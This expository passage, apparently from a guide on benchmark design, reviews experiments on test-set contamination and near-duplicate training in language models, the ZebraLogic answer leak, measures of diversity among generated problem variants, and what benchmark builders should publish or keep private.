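Leaked test questions are more diluted in a model's main training. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models (up to 344 million parameters) whose training text contained varying numbers of exact copies of the MATH test set. Their scores rose with the number of copies, but the gains came from memorization. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect.

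### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the half-benchmark experiment on Olmo 3 Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, using three benchmarks:

- **MuSR.** They used its 250 murder mysteries, in which the solver has to work out which of two suspects is guilty. Each story comes with a tree of facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity. The researchers had GPT-4 write a new story from the same tree, in some cases after changing facts that didn't affect the answer.
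- **ZebraLogic.** For these logic-grid puzzles, they reworded the text, shuffled the clues, or replaced categories, for example turning colours into shapes.
- **MBPP.** They reworded its short Python tasks and had Claude Opus 4.5 write alternative programs, which had to pass the original tests.

Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote step-by-step reasoning for Olmo to train on. The table shows Olmo's accuracy in percent. "Similar texts" are the items in Olmo 3's own training data whose embeddings are closest to the benchmark's, excluding duplicates. The researchers compare the scores on both halves of each benchmark with that benchmark's single starting score, which is shown in the "unseen" column.

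| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: True Detective) | | | |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| New story, innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar texts | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
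| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Reworded, shuffled, new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar texts | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Reworded tasks, new programs | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, Olmo gained 20 to 22 points on both halves. Training on a duplicate of a story gave it no visible advantage on that story, so the gain can't have come from memorizing who the murderer was. Olmo more likely learned from its teacher how to work through stories of this kind. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning, Olmo reached only 81% to 83%. Opus itself scores 91.6% on MuSR and GPT-4.1 mini scores 84.0%, so Olmo ended up a little below its teacher in both cases.

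Olmo's score on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed flat, but it was near chance both before and after the training. These puzzles may have been too hard for Olmo even if its reasoning had improved somewhat.

The results for ZebraLogic were much weaker. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, while rewording alone had little effect. Combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. The researchers tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles, and the teacher's reasoning about them, too different from the test.

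Olmo had also trained on exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzles before the experiment began, so many of the "unseen" items were not new to it. Its developers measured its score during that original training, and it rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in the stage that contained the copies. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused that rise, but the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates.

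ARC-Challenge is also a weak control for ZebraLogic, because a model could become much better at logic grids without learning any of the school science that ARC-Challenge tests.

Training on exact duplicates raised Olmo's accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half of MBPP but only 2.4 on the unseen half, which suggests that the model mostly memorized the solutions. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval by 11.7 points, so the gain was not specific to MBPP.

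One possible reason is that the duplicates were good teaching material. For the alternative programs, Opus was prompted to take a different approach from the earlier solutions and to explain each line in a comment. Chance may also have contributed. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so if the scores are treated as independent, the 7.2-point gain on unseen tasks is only about 1.5 standard errors. The HumanEval gain is about 2.2 standard errors.

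Training on similar texts didn't clearly help on any of the three benchmarks, and on ZebraLogic it lowered accuracy by 14 points. These results might mean that only duplicates help, although the texts used for MuSR were not very similar to its problems. The closest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.40, and the researchers found nothing resembling a MuSR problem among them.

The training stories were of the same type as those in the unseen half of MuSR but did not duplicate them. Fresh stories from the same generator would probably have raised the score just as much, even though a duplicate filter would not be expected to remove them.

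### A more realistic dose

In those experiments, Olmo trained only on duplicates. Duplicates make up a far smaller share of real training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues next mixed a small number into ordinary training examples.

They based the rate of added duplicates on their estimate for MBPP, which was 4 duplicates of a given problem per 10,000 examples. (About 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts were duplicates, and 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004.) They applied this rate to MuSR because Olmo 3's data contained no MuSR duplicates, so the only ones in the mix would be those they added.

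The clean training set had 10,000 ordinary examples. For the contaminated set, the researchers made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR stories and swapped them in for 500 of the ordinary examples. The duplicates made up 5% of this set, but those of any one story made up only 0.04%. A third set used four exact copies of each story instead of semantic duplicates.

They trained three base models for ten passes through each set. The table shows accuracy in percent after the tenth pass, averaged over 20 answers per question.

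| Model | Half | Before | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen stories by 11.4 points for Olmo, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5, compared with clean training. All three differences are statistically significant. Gains were larger in an earlier version of the experiment, at 13 to 19 points, according to *soft contamination*, a page on co-author Gavin Leech's website.

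Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on seen stories by 13 to 17 points. The gains on unseen stories, which had no duplicate in the training data, were two-thirds to three-quarters as large. Training on exact copies led to much more memorization. Both Qwen models then got almost every seen story right, but they did no better on unseen stories than after training on semantic duplicates.

The Olmo result is the least secure, because about half of the final gap between its clean and contaminated versions comes from the clean one getting worse. After five passes, the clean version scored 57.4% on unseen stories and the contaminated version scored 56.5%. The clean version then fell by 6.4 points while the contaminated one rose by 5.9. Comparing the contaminated version's final score with the clean version's score after five passes gives a gain of only 5 points. The Qwen results don't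 have this problem, because both clean versions were still improving.

The dose may also be less realistic than it looks. If each MBPP problem has closer to the tens to a hundred duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues mention elsewhere, the dose is more than a thousand times too high. It is also based on the rate for common programming tasks, while the natural duplicate rate for MuSR in Olmo 3's data was zero. However, the researchers expect closed training sets to contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's because many developers now deliberately reword training text.

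The gain for larger models is hard to estimate. Each story has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%. Olmo started at about that score and stayed there after clean training, but four duplicates per story were enough to raise it above 50%. A model as strong as Opus, which already solves 91.6% of the stories, could gain at most 8.4 points.

The fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so full training could have a larger or smaller effect. The lack of transfer to other mysteries is also uncertain, because the contaminated Qwen3 improved modestly on True Detective, so its gain wasn't entirely shallow.

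### Is it contamination or learning?

A model that does better on stories it has never seen has learned something, but researchers disagree about whether that kind of learning should count toward a benchmark score.

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect. On their definition, a model is contaminated if its score on a benchmark is higher than its performance elsewhere would predict, however that came about. They distinguish three types, which correspond closely to the three effects at the start of this section:

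| Type | The model does unexpectedly worse on | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | Reworded versions of the test items | Worst |
| Sample-specific | New items of the same kind | Intermediate |
| Benchmark-specific | Other benchmarks for the same task | By far the least severe |

One method detects contamination by comparing a model with about 20 others. A curve fitted to the other models' scores predicts a model's score on the original benchmark from its score on a second one. In an illustrative example, a model scores 60% on the second benchmark, which predicts 37% on the original. It scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation from contamination is 35 percentage points.

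By this standard, Olmo's 20-point gain on MuSR would be at most the mildest type, since the model did equally well on stories it hadn't been trained on. But the method can only show that a model differs from the others in the comparison. If every model had gained equally from duplicates, the curve would include that gain and none of them would look contaminated.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, go further in defending such training. They use "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of a test's tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer exercises to the data. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and "not a malpractice", but they object that some models get more of it than others, which makes comparisons unfair.

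Researchers compared 56 base models released before and after November 2023. With equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. After this, the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

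Memorized test items probably don't explain the newer models' original lead. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation of the question. The newer models scored higher when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models had probably just had more training on multiple-choice questions.

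Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning all models on the same task data before testing them. For GSM8K, that data included MetaMathQA, the collection of rewritten problems that MetaMath-13B trained on, so every model was trained on variants. This method only works for models that an evaluator can fine-tune, and it measures how a model performs after the extra training, which may differ from the performance its users get.

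Spiesberger and colleagues are more concerned about what people infer from rising scores on reasoning benchmarks. They argue that these scores mix real improvements in ability with the effect of growing training sets that contain more and more test-like material. They also discuss an objection to their work, that developers may not need models that handle unfamiliar tasks if they can train them on every common one. They reply that developers should then say that this is their aim, and that even a model that is perfect on familiar kinds of task may not cope with new ones.

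Whether a score gain from training on near-duplicates is misleading depends on what the benchmark is for. MBPP consists of ordinary tasks that programmers need done, so a model that has practised similar tasks is more useful, and its higher score reflects that. Few people need computer-generated murder mysteries solved, so MuSR is useful mainly as a sign of how well a model reasons through long texts in general. A gain that appears only on MuSR is misleading about that broader ability.

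### Do people improve on variants?

Test publishers face the same question when candidates practise on old exams. In *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items*, Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004) gave 406 American undergraduates two 27-question mathematics tests in a row. Everyone took the same second test, which consisted of retired questions from the GRE, the graduate admissions test.

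The first test came in six forms. For each question on the second test, a student had already seen one of the following on the first: a variant with the same mathematics but different names, numbers and setting; a method-changing variant; or an unrelated question of similar difficulty from the same area of mathematics. The researchers divided the second test into three sets of nine questions, and the table shows the average number correct in each set, adjusted for the students' ability.

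| Earlier question | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mathematics, new surface | 6.73 | 6.19 | 5.65 |
| Unrelated question | 6.92 | 5.72 | 5.23 |
| Method-changing variant | 6.32 | 5.04 | 4.83 |

Students who had met a variant with the same mathematics did about 5 percentage points better in sets B and C than those who had met an unrelated question. In set A they did 2 points worse, but the difference was not significant. These differences correspond, in students, to the difference between the seen and unseen halves, because the comparison group had also practised the same kind of mathematics. They are much smaller than the gains in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but the students saw each variant once, not 16 times.

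Students scored 4 to 8 points lower after seeing a variant that required a different method than after seeing an unrelated question, although the drop in set C was not quite statistically significant. Some students apparently recognized the picture or story and reused a method that no longer worked. Huang and colleagues saw the same mistake in language models on *MATH-Perturb*.

Half the students also received explanations of the questions they got wrong on the first test. This made no significant difference to their scores on the second test. Morley and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been too brief, or the mathematics too unfamiliar, and leave open whether longer coaching would help.

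They also distinguish between two ways of benefiting from practice. A student may learn to recognize a question about rates and solve it as a rate problem, which is what the test is meant to measure. Practice may instead teach the student that the answer to any question about jelly beans is the sum of the two numbers, which isn't the intended skill even if the rule works for every variant in the family.

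Unseen items from the same benchmark can't always separate these two kinds of learning, because the jelly-bean rule may work on them too. Method-changing variants can separate them, because the rule gives wrong answers on those variants. Morley and colleagues therefore suggest that publishers write item models in pairs, with the two models producing questions that look alike but need different mathematics. Coaching schools would then have a reason to teach the mathematics itself, and publishers wouldn't object to the resulting higher scores.

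## How is the diversity of generated variants measured?

Diversity can mean how far the variants are from the seed problem, how much they differ from one another, or how much of school arithmetic the finished test covers. Variants can be diverse by one of these measures and not by another. If the seed is Maya's pencil problem, ten variants about bakers might all be far from it but close to each other, and a test can contain hundreds of varied stories but no fractions.

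A variant's distance from its seed affects how easily a model could recognize a problem it has seen. The spread among variants of the same seed affects how much each extra variant adds to the test. The whole test's coverage determines how far an evaluator can generalize from the score. Most published diversity figures measure spread by comparing words or embeddings, which doesn't directly show what a problem tests.

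### Counting word sequences

The simplest measure, distinct-n, is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of sequences. Maya's problem and Omar's value variant each have 19 three-word sequences and share four, including "how many pencils". That leaves 34 different sequences out of 38, a score of 0.89. Maya's problem and the baker's have 35 sequences in total, all different, so they score the maximum of 1 even though both require the same calculation.

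Self-BLEU measures repetition across the texts in a set, so a high value means low diversity. It adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation based on how many of a text's word sequences also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each text against all the others and averages the results.

Self-BLEU also depends on text length. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the entropy of word frequencies to measure diversity in BENCHMAKER, a system that writes a benchmark from a short description of what it should test. This entropy is high when a set uses many different words about equally often.

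### Average distance and the Vendi score

To compare meanings as well as words, researchers usually embed every text and average the distance between each pair, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity. This average can stay high even when much of the set is repeated. Ten problems with no similarity to one another have an average distance of 1. Replacing five of them with exact copies of the other five makes half the set redundant, but 40 of the 45 pairs are still at distance 1, so the average falls only to 0.89.

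Ecologists have a similar problem when they describe a forest. If 91 of 100 trees are oaks and the other nine each belong to a different species, the forest has ten species but is nearly an oak wood. To reflect this, ecologists calculate an effective number of species from each species' share of the trees, p:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Ten equally common species have an effective number of 10, while the oak wood's is 1.65.

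Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022) extends this idea to items that nobody has sorted into species. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all n items, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself. Dividing every entry by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, written λ, take the place of the species' shares. Eigenvalues describe how much the items vary in independent directions, and one very large eigenvalue means that the items are nearly all alike. For the usual similarity measures, these eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, as shares do. The Vendi score is

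VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Suppose every pair among ten items has a similarity of 0.9. One eigenvalue is then (1 + 9 × 0.9)/10 = 0.91, and the other nine are (1 − 0.9)/10 = 0.01. These are the same shares as in the oak wood, so the result is the same:

exp(−0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01) = exp(0.086 + 0.414) ≈ 1.65

The ten items have a Vendi score below 2, which means they count as fewer than two distinct items. Ten identical items would score 1, and ten items with no similarity to each other would score 10. The set with five exact copies scores 5, so the Vendi score fully reflects the redundancy, while the average distance barely changes.

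The score also rises with the size of the set. If 100 items all have pairwise similarities of 0.9, their Vendi score is 2.18, which is higher than the score of a smaller set with the same similarities. A builder should therefore compare Vendi scores only between sets of the same size.

### Which measure works best?

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They separate diversity into variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). For each component, they built series of five sets, each with 10,000 items, in which only that component changed. In one series, the number of topics rose from 10 to 50. They then checked whether each measure ranked the five sets correctly.

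Six measures, including average distance and the Vendi score, ordered artificial datasets by diversity almost perfectly, but none did so on sentences from Wikipedia. The Vendi score's rank correlation there averaged 0.77 over the three components, where 1 would be a perfect order. The best measure, Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and summarizes its structure, averaged 0.88. The correlation for average distance fell to about half its value on the artificial data, and Su and colleagues advise against using this measure.

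For variety, they recommend Chamfer distance, the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. This suits a builder worried about near-copies, because an item with an exact copy contributes zero to the average, however different the rest of the set is.

These rankings depend partly on the embedding model. Average distance measured variety and balance poorly with one model and reasonably well with another. The test also used topics as its categories, so it shows how well a measure detects a mixture of subjects, but not whether it can detect that two arithmetic problems need different methods.

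### A new story can look like a new skill

The table shows how similar the four pencil variants are to Maya's problem by word count, with 1 for identical counts.

| Variant | Similarity to the seed | Same method as the seed? |
|---|---|---|
| Value (Omar's packs of 15) | 0.78 | Yes |
| Reworded | 0.71 | Yes |
| Method-changing (packs for 7 friends) | 0.62 | No |
| Retold (the baker's rolls) | 0.27 | Yes |

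The baker's problem is by far the most distant from the seed, although it has the same numbers, calculation and answer. The variant that changes the method looks much closer.

This also distorts the spread within the family. The average distance between the four variants is 0.62. Removing the method-changing variant raises the average to 0.71, because that variant shares many words with the others. Removing the baker's problem instead lowers it to 0.42. A builder who selected variants to maximize this measure would therefore discard the method-changing variant, the only one that tests something new.

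Embeddings often make the same mistake. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) tested them on olympiad problems. One problem is to find every positive integer n such that, for each divisor d of n, d + 1 is either prime or also a divisor of n. In a retold version, a theatre manager arranges n seats in rows of equal length and considers making each row one seat longer. The test also included look-alikes that keep much of the original's notation but change the mathematics.

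Seven embedding models searched a collection of 117,088 problems for an equivalent version of each of about 15,000 query problems. Even the best models ranked the equivalent first only about 5% of the time on average. For the most heavily disguised versions, such as the theatre problem, the figure was at most 0.01%.

*Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) examined 500 of these queries with two embedding models. In one case, a copy of the query with one inequality sign reversed had a similarity of 0.860 to the original, while an equivalent problem with renamed variables had a similarity of 0.821. In at least 95% of the failures, the problem that ranked first shared more wording with the query than the correct match did.

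The planted look-alikes make this search unusually hard, but a benchmark with method-changing variants contains the same kind of look-alikes, so its builder faces the same difficulty. The problem also occurs in physics. In a small test with statements about an idealized engine, *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) found that embeddings reflected the phrasing much more than the correctness of the physics.

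### Why is 0.99 not stricter than 0.85?

Many builders only remove items whose similarity to another item exceeds a cut-off. Most cut-offs are based on embeddings, but Singh and colleagues used word counts for GSM-SEM, with a limit of 0.85.

*SAND-Math* (Manem, Brahma et al., 2025) used a language model to write difficult mathematics problems from scratch, then removed near-duplicates at a similarity cut-off of 0.99. This eliminated 1,293 of 17,578 problems, or about 7%. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen et al., 2026) generated 1,859 programming problems from 196 seeds and flagged any pair whose descriptions had a similarity above 0.85.

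The two teams used different embedding models, so their cut-offs are on different scales, and the lower one does not necessarily catch pairs that are less alike. Manem and colleagues also used a cut-off of 0.85, with another embedding model, when they compared their problems with web pages, and that step removed only 4% of the problems.

Cosine similarity scales differ between embedding models because of how the models are trained. Training mainly teaches a model to place related texts closer together than unrelated ones. Many models also place all their embeddings within a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity.

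Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six embedding models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs about equally well, but 17.5% of the pairs passed a cosine cut-off of 0.8 with one model and 84.5% with another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.763 for one model and 0.189 for another.

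According to *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), a similarity of 0.71 is a strong match with the embedding model BGE-small, while E5-small gives most pairs of different texts a similarity near 0.85 and needs a cut-off of about 0.92 for comparable results. Ten different texts with pairwise similarities of 0.85 would have a Vendi score of only 2.0, so a low diversity score may reflect the embedding model more than the texts.

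Tacheny fits a curve that converts each model's cosines to the human scale. At a cut-off of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people also considered very similar ranged from 29% to 73% across the six models before this correction, and from 79% to 86% after it. A builder could fit such a curve to pairs of problems that experts have labelled as needing the same method or different ones. But the curve always rises, so it never reverses the order of two pairs, and if the method-changing problem is closer to the seed than the baker's problem is, it will still be closer after the correction.

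Even a carefully chosen cut-off can therefore remove the wrong variants. In part of CreativeBench, for instance, each new version of a programming problem bans something the previous solution relied on, such as a particular operator. The sentence stating the ban may hardly change the description's embedding, but the solver has to find a different program.

### Varied questions and valid questions

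Faulty questions can raise a diversity score, since a question that makes no sense may be unlike any other. Benchmark builders therefore need to know how many questions are usable.

*YourBench* (2025) describes a system that writes test questions from documents. Its developers compared the diversity and validity of questions written by different language models. Their diversity score combined the average distance between embeddings with how evenly the questions were spread over clusters of similar ones. To assess validity, twenty annotators checked about 2,000 questions, with three ratings per question, and counted a question as valid if it was clear, sensible and answerable from its document.

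About 85% of the questions were valid. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest reported validity, 96%, but low diversity, because it often asked routine questions. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.93 for diversity with somewhat lower validity. DeepSeek V3 did well on both, with a diversity score of 0.90. These diversity scores are relative to the other models in the comparison, so 0.93 doesn't mean 93% of the questions were distinct.

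*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4.1. Its questions were clear and correct, but on average they were more similar to one another than those of most other models.

YourBench also removes near-duplicates. It groups questions with similarities above 0.9, keeps one from each group, and weights it by the size of the group, so a question kept from a group of eight counts eight times. This leaves fewer questions to run and preserves the emphasis of the original set, but the score depends on a few ideas as heavily as before.

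### Fifty exercises, 13 or 16 distinct ones

Another way to measure diversity is to have experts sort the items into groups. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025) compared expert sorting with the Vendi score in *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks*. Their generation method, CreativeDC, prompts a model to write a Python exercise in two stages. The model first lists unusual ideas about a theme, such as cooking, without regard to programming. It then turns one idea into an exercise on a given concept, such as loops.

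The researchers generated 50 exercises for each of 20 combinations of theme and concept. The average Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct exercises in a set, was about 13. To avoid rewarding faulty exercises, they also calculated the score using only those that another model judged valid, relevant and understandable. That average was about 12, compared with about 8 for simpler prompts.

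Fifty exercises would score about 13 if every pair had a similarity of 0.5, even though they would form no groups, so a score of 13 doesn't mean that the exercises fall into 13 groups.

Three experts in programming education then sorted exercises by meaning. They formed about 16 clusters from the usable exercises in a set of 50 from CreativeDC, compared with about 9 for a prompt that told the model to think step by step. CreativeDC also had the higher Vendi score, but with only two methods to compare, the score and the experts' sorting could easily have matched by chance. Each expert also worked on a different theme, so the study can't show whether two experts would form the same clusters.

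CreativeDC's extra variety may be mostly in the stories. All 50 exercises in a set practise the same programming concept, and the first stage of the prompt explores only the theme. The experts compared 60 pairs of exercises for novelty and preferred CreativeDC's in 97% of them, and the reasons that Nguyen and colleagues quote are about imaginative or lifelike settings. Such settings are useful for keeping students interested, but they add less to a test of whether a model can program.

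### Changing equations instead of text

Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, studied variants made for training small models. In one approach, GPT-5-mini rewrote a word problem directly. In the other, it changed the equations in a version of the problem written for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and then wrote a new word problem to match them. SymPy calculated the answer.

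To compare the two, the researchers made ten variants of each of 100 seeds and measured the cosine distances within each family. The distance averaged 0.37 for variants made from equations and 0.07 for variants made by rewriting. If all the pairs in a family were equally similar, these averages would correspond to Vendi scores of about 3.9 and 1.5 out of 10.

The equations contain no story, which explains part of the difference. When GPT-5-mini rewrote a problem about Liza buying butter for cookies, every variant kept Liza, the butter and the types of cookie. When it started from equations, it had to invent new characters and a new setting. Yeo and colleagues found that the mathematics also varied more, but the distance doesn't separate this effect from the change in story. They could isolate the effect of the mathematics by giving every variant the same characters and setting before embedding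 it.

The fivefold difference in distance also had little effect on the accuracy of models trained on the problems. The researchers trained two small models with two learning methods each. In three of the four comparisons, average accuracy on mathematics tests was 1.2 to 2.1 points higher with the equation-based problems, and in the fourth it was 0.6 points lower.

### Coverage of methods

A more direct approach is to list the skills or solution methods that a test should cover and label each item with the ones it needs. The builder can then count how many of them appear and use the ecologists' formula to see how evenly they are represented. For example, a test might have 91 problems that need multiplication followed by subtraction, and one problem for each of nine other methods. It covers ten methods, but like the oak wood, it has an effective number of only 1.65.

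Labeling value variants by solution method can take almost no work, because all variants from a template with a single solution formula share the same method. Other variants need an expert or an LLM judge to label them, and the label for a case like the inverse pencil problem depends on how narrowly the builder defines a method.

Wen and colleagues describe three degrees of relatedness that a benchmark builder can use to group problems. Problems show "invariance" if they are the same problem in a different form, "resonance" if they share an idea or proof strategy, and "affinity" if they only belong to the same area of mathematics. Grouping only by invariance counts two problems that depend on the same trick as separate, while grouping by affinity counts all number theory problems as the same. For most benchmarks, resonance is probably closest to what the builder wants to count, but it is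 the hardest to judge.

### Which models solve which items?

Items can be compared by which models solve them, without labelling their methods. If two items test the same skill, the same models should tend to solve both. Suppose six models attempt the pencil problems, and the same four solve Maya's and the baker's. The distance between those two problems, measured as the share of models whose results differ, is then 0. If two of those four fail the method-changing variant and one of the other two models solves it, three of the six results differ from those on Maya's problem, and the distance is 0.5. By this measure the baker's problem is closer to Maya's than the method-changing variant is, while by wording it is farther away.

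Yuan and colleagues used this measure, averaged over all pairs of items, to evaluate BENCHMAKER, and they call it knowledge diversity. GPT-4o mini wrote 500 multiple-choice questions for each of the seven subjects in MATH, and the researchers ran each version of the system three times. The table compares the generated questions with those in MATH.

| Questions | Entropy of words | Average embedding distance | Average difference in which models solve them |
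|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.054 | 0.665 | 0.349 |
| Simple prompt | 7.091 | 0.618 | 0.365 |
| Randomly assigned attributes added | 8.265 | 0.675 | 0.360 |
| Most differently worded of five drafts kept | 8.652 | 0.677 | 0.366 |
| Full system | 8.976 | 0.681 | 0.403 |

Giving the model randomly chosen attributes for each question and keeping the most differently worded of five drafts each made the questions more varied in wording and meaning than those in MATH. But neither step changed knowledge diversity much, and the questions didn't separate the models in new ways.

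Knowledge diversity rose in the full system, after the researchers added steps that made the questions harder. This may not mean that the questions tested a wider range of skills, because the measure also depends on difficulty. A test that is too easy will score low on diversity even if it covers many skills. If results on different items are independent and each model solves 90% of items, results on two items will differ for only 18% of models on average, compared with 50% when each model solves half.

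Differences in difficulty between items can also be mistaken for differences in the skills they test. Suppose a value variant of Maya's problem has 7,346 packs of 1,289 pencils. Strong models might solve both versions, while weak models solve only the original. The variant would then appear to test a new skill, although only the arithmetic is harder.

Chance also adds to the distance, because a model's results vary from run to run. Averaging many attempts by each model, as Hou and colleagues did, would reduce this noise. An evaluator could also predict each result from the model's overall ability and the item's difficulty, then compare only the deviations from those predictions. This method would require results from many models with different strengths and weaknesses.

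*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a method for finding unsuitable benchmark items. The method ranks models by performance, has each model answer an item repeatedly, and tracks how the answers change from weaker to stronger models. The same data could help distinguish a variant that is merely harder from one that needs a different skill.

If an evaluator only wants to compare a particular group of models, differences in the models' results across variants may be more useful than differences in the variants' text. Differences in results show whether another variant adds information about those models, and the effective number of items captures the same thing for standard errors. They are less suitable for measuring coverage, because results can't distinguish two unrelated skills if every model in the group has both.

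BENCHMAKER doesn't generate problems from seeds, so Yuan and colleagues' results can't show how well the measure separates variants of the same seed. Huang and colleagues' MATH-Perturb results could be used to test this directly, because 18 models attempted every seed, its value variant and its method-changing variant. If the measure works, the models' results on a seed should differ more from their results on its method-changing variant than from those on its value variant, even after correcting for difficulty.

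## What should a benchmark builder publish, and what should stay private?

Other researchers can check a benchmark's answers, difficulty and diversity only if they can see it, but anything its builder publishes can end up in training data. The table shows this trade-off for each part of a benchmark. A random seed, unlike a seed problem, is a number that starts a program's random draws. The same code with the same random seed and settings always produces the same variants.

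| Part | What others can check if it is public | What a model can train on |
|---|---|---|
| Seed problems | Whether each variant keeps its seed's method and difficulty | The method, which also solves every value variant |
| Solutions | Whether the answer key is right | The steps of the method |
| Templates | Missing conditions, unrealistic values, wrong formulas | Many new variants with computed answers |
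| Generating code, including prompts and filters | How the builder made and selected the variants | As many new variants as the code can produce |
| Random seeds | Whether the code really produces the published test | Nothing by themselves, but the exact test when combined with the code |
| Finished variants | Ambiguous wording, faulty items, scoring mistakes | The test items themselves |

Publishing finished variants lets other researchers check them for errors. Singh and colleagues found the GSM-Symbolic problem about cod that was missing weights because those variants are public. Nobody could check the GSM-NoOp clauses this way, so it is still unclear how much of the largest drop of 2024 came from ambiguous wording.

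Keeping the seeds private achieves little if they come from a public benchmark such as GSM8K, because models may have seen them already. Hiding the solutions helps only if they are hard to work out, but a computer can solve many puzzles in a moment.

### The ZebraLogic leak

*ZebraLogic* (2025) describes a test of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, 40 at each of 25 sizes, which a program generated from templates for different kinds of clue. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) hosts the public version without answers. According to *Zebra Logic Bench*, Ai2's list of the project's files, the answers are in a separate file to prevent leaks. Users must log in, share contact details and accept some conditions to open that file. Its page, *ZebraLogicBench-private*, showed 13,832 downloads in a month, though many were probably repeats.

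Ai2 also develops Olmo 3. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set word for word in that model's reinforcement-learning data, including at least 70% of the grids that were 4×4 or larger. The copies included solutions, so restricting the file did not keep answers out of training, whether they came from that file or elsewhere.

Ai2's later correction protects future models, but not those already trained on the data. Outsiders could find the leak only because Ai2 publishes its training data. The same mistake at a company with private data would probably have gone unnoticed.

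### Exposure before publication

A benchmark can also reach a model's developer before anyone publishes it. Singh and colleagues, for example, sent seed questions, worked solutions, and drafts with their answers to language models, including OpenAI's. They also used a language model to help grade the final tests, which required sending it the answers.

Whether a company trains on the problems it is sent depends on its terms for the type of account. A builder should read those terms and save a copy on the day the problems are sent, since the terms can change. None of the studies described here traced a leak to this route, so the size of the risk is unknown.

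Builders can avoid some of this exposure by writing variants with templates, or with a downloadable model on their own computers. They can also grade answers with a local program, so that the answer key never leaves their computers. But anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's service has to send the developer the questions, so the test is no longer fully private after that.

### Does fresh sampling solve the problem?

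A builder could publish the generator and draw new problems for every test. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a public library of more than 100 problem generators and argues that it eliminates concerns about memorization, because no two generated problems are identical. But some generators will eventually repeat problems. The pencil template, for example, can produce only 22,380 different texts.

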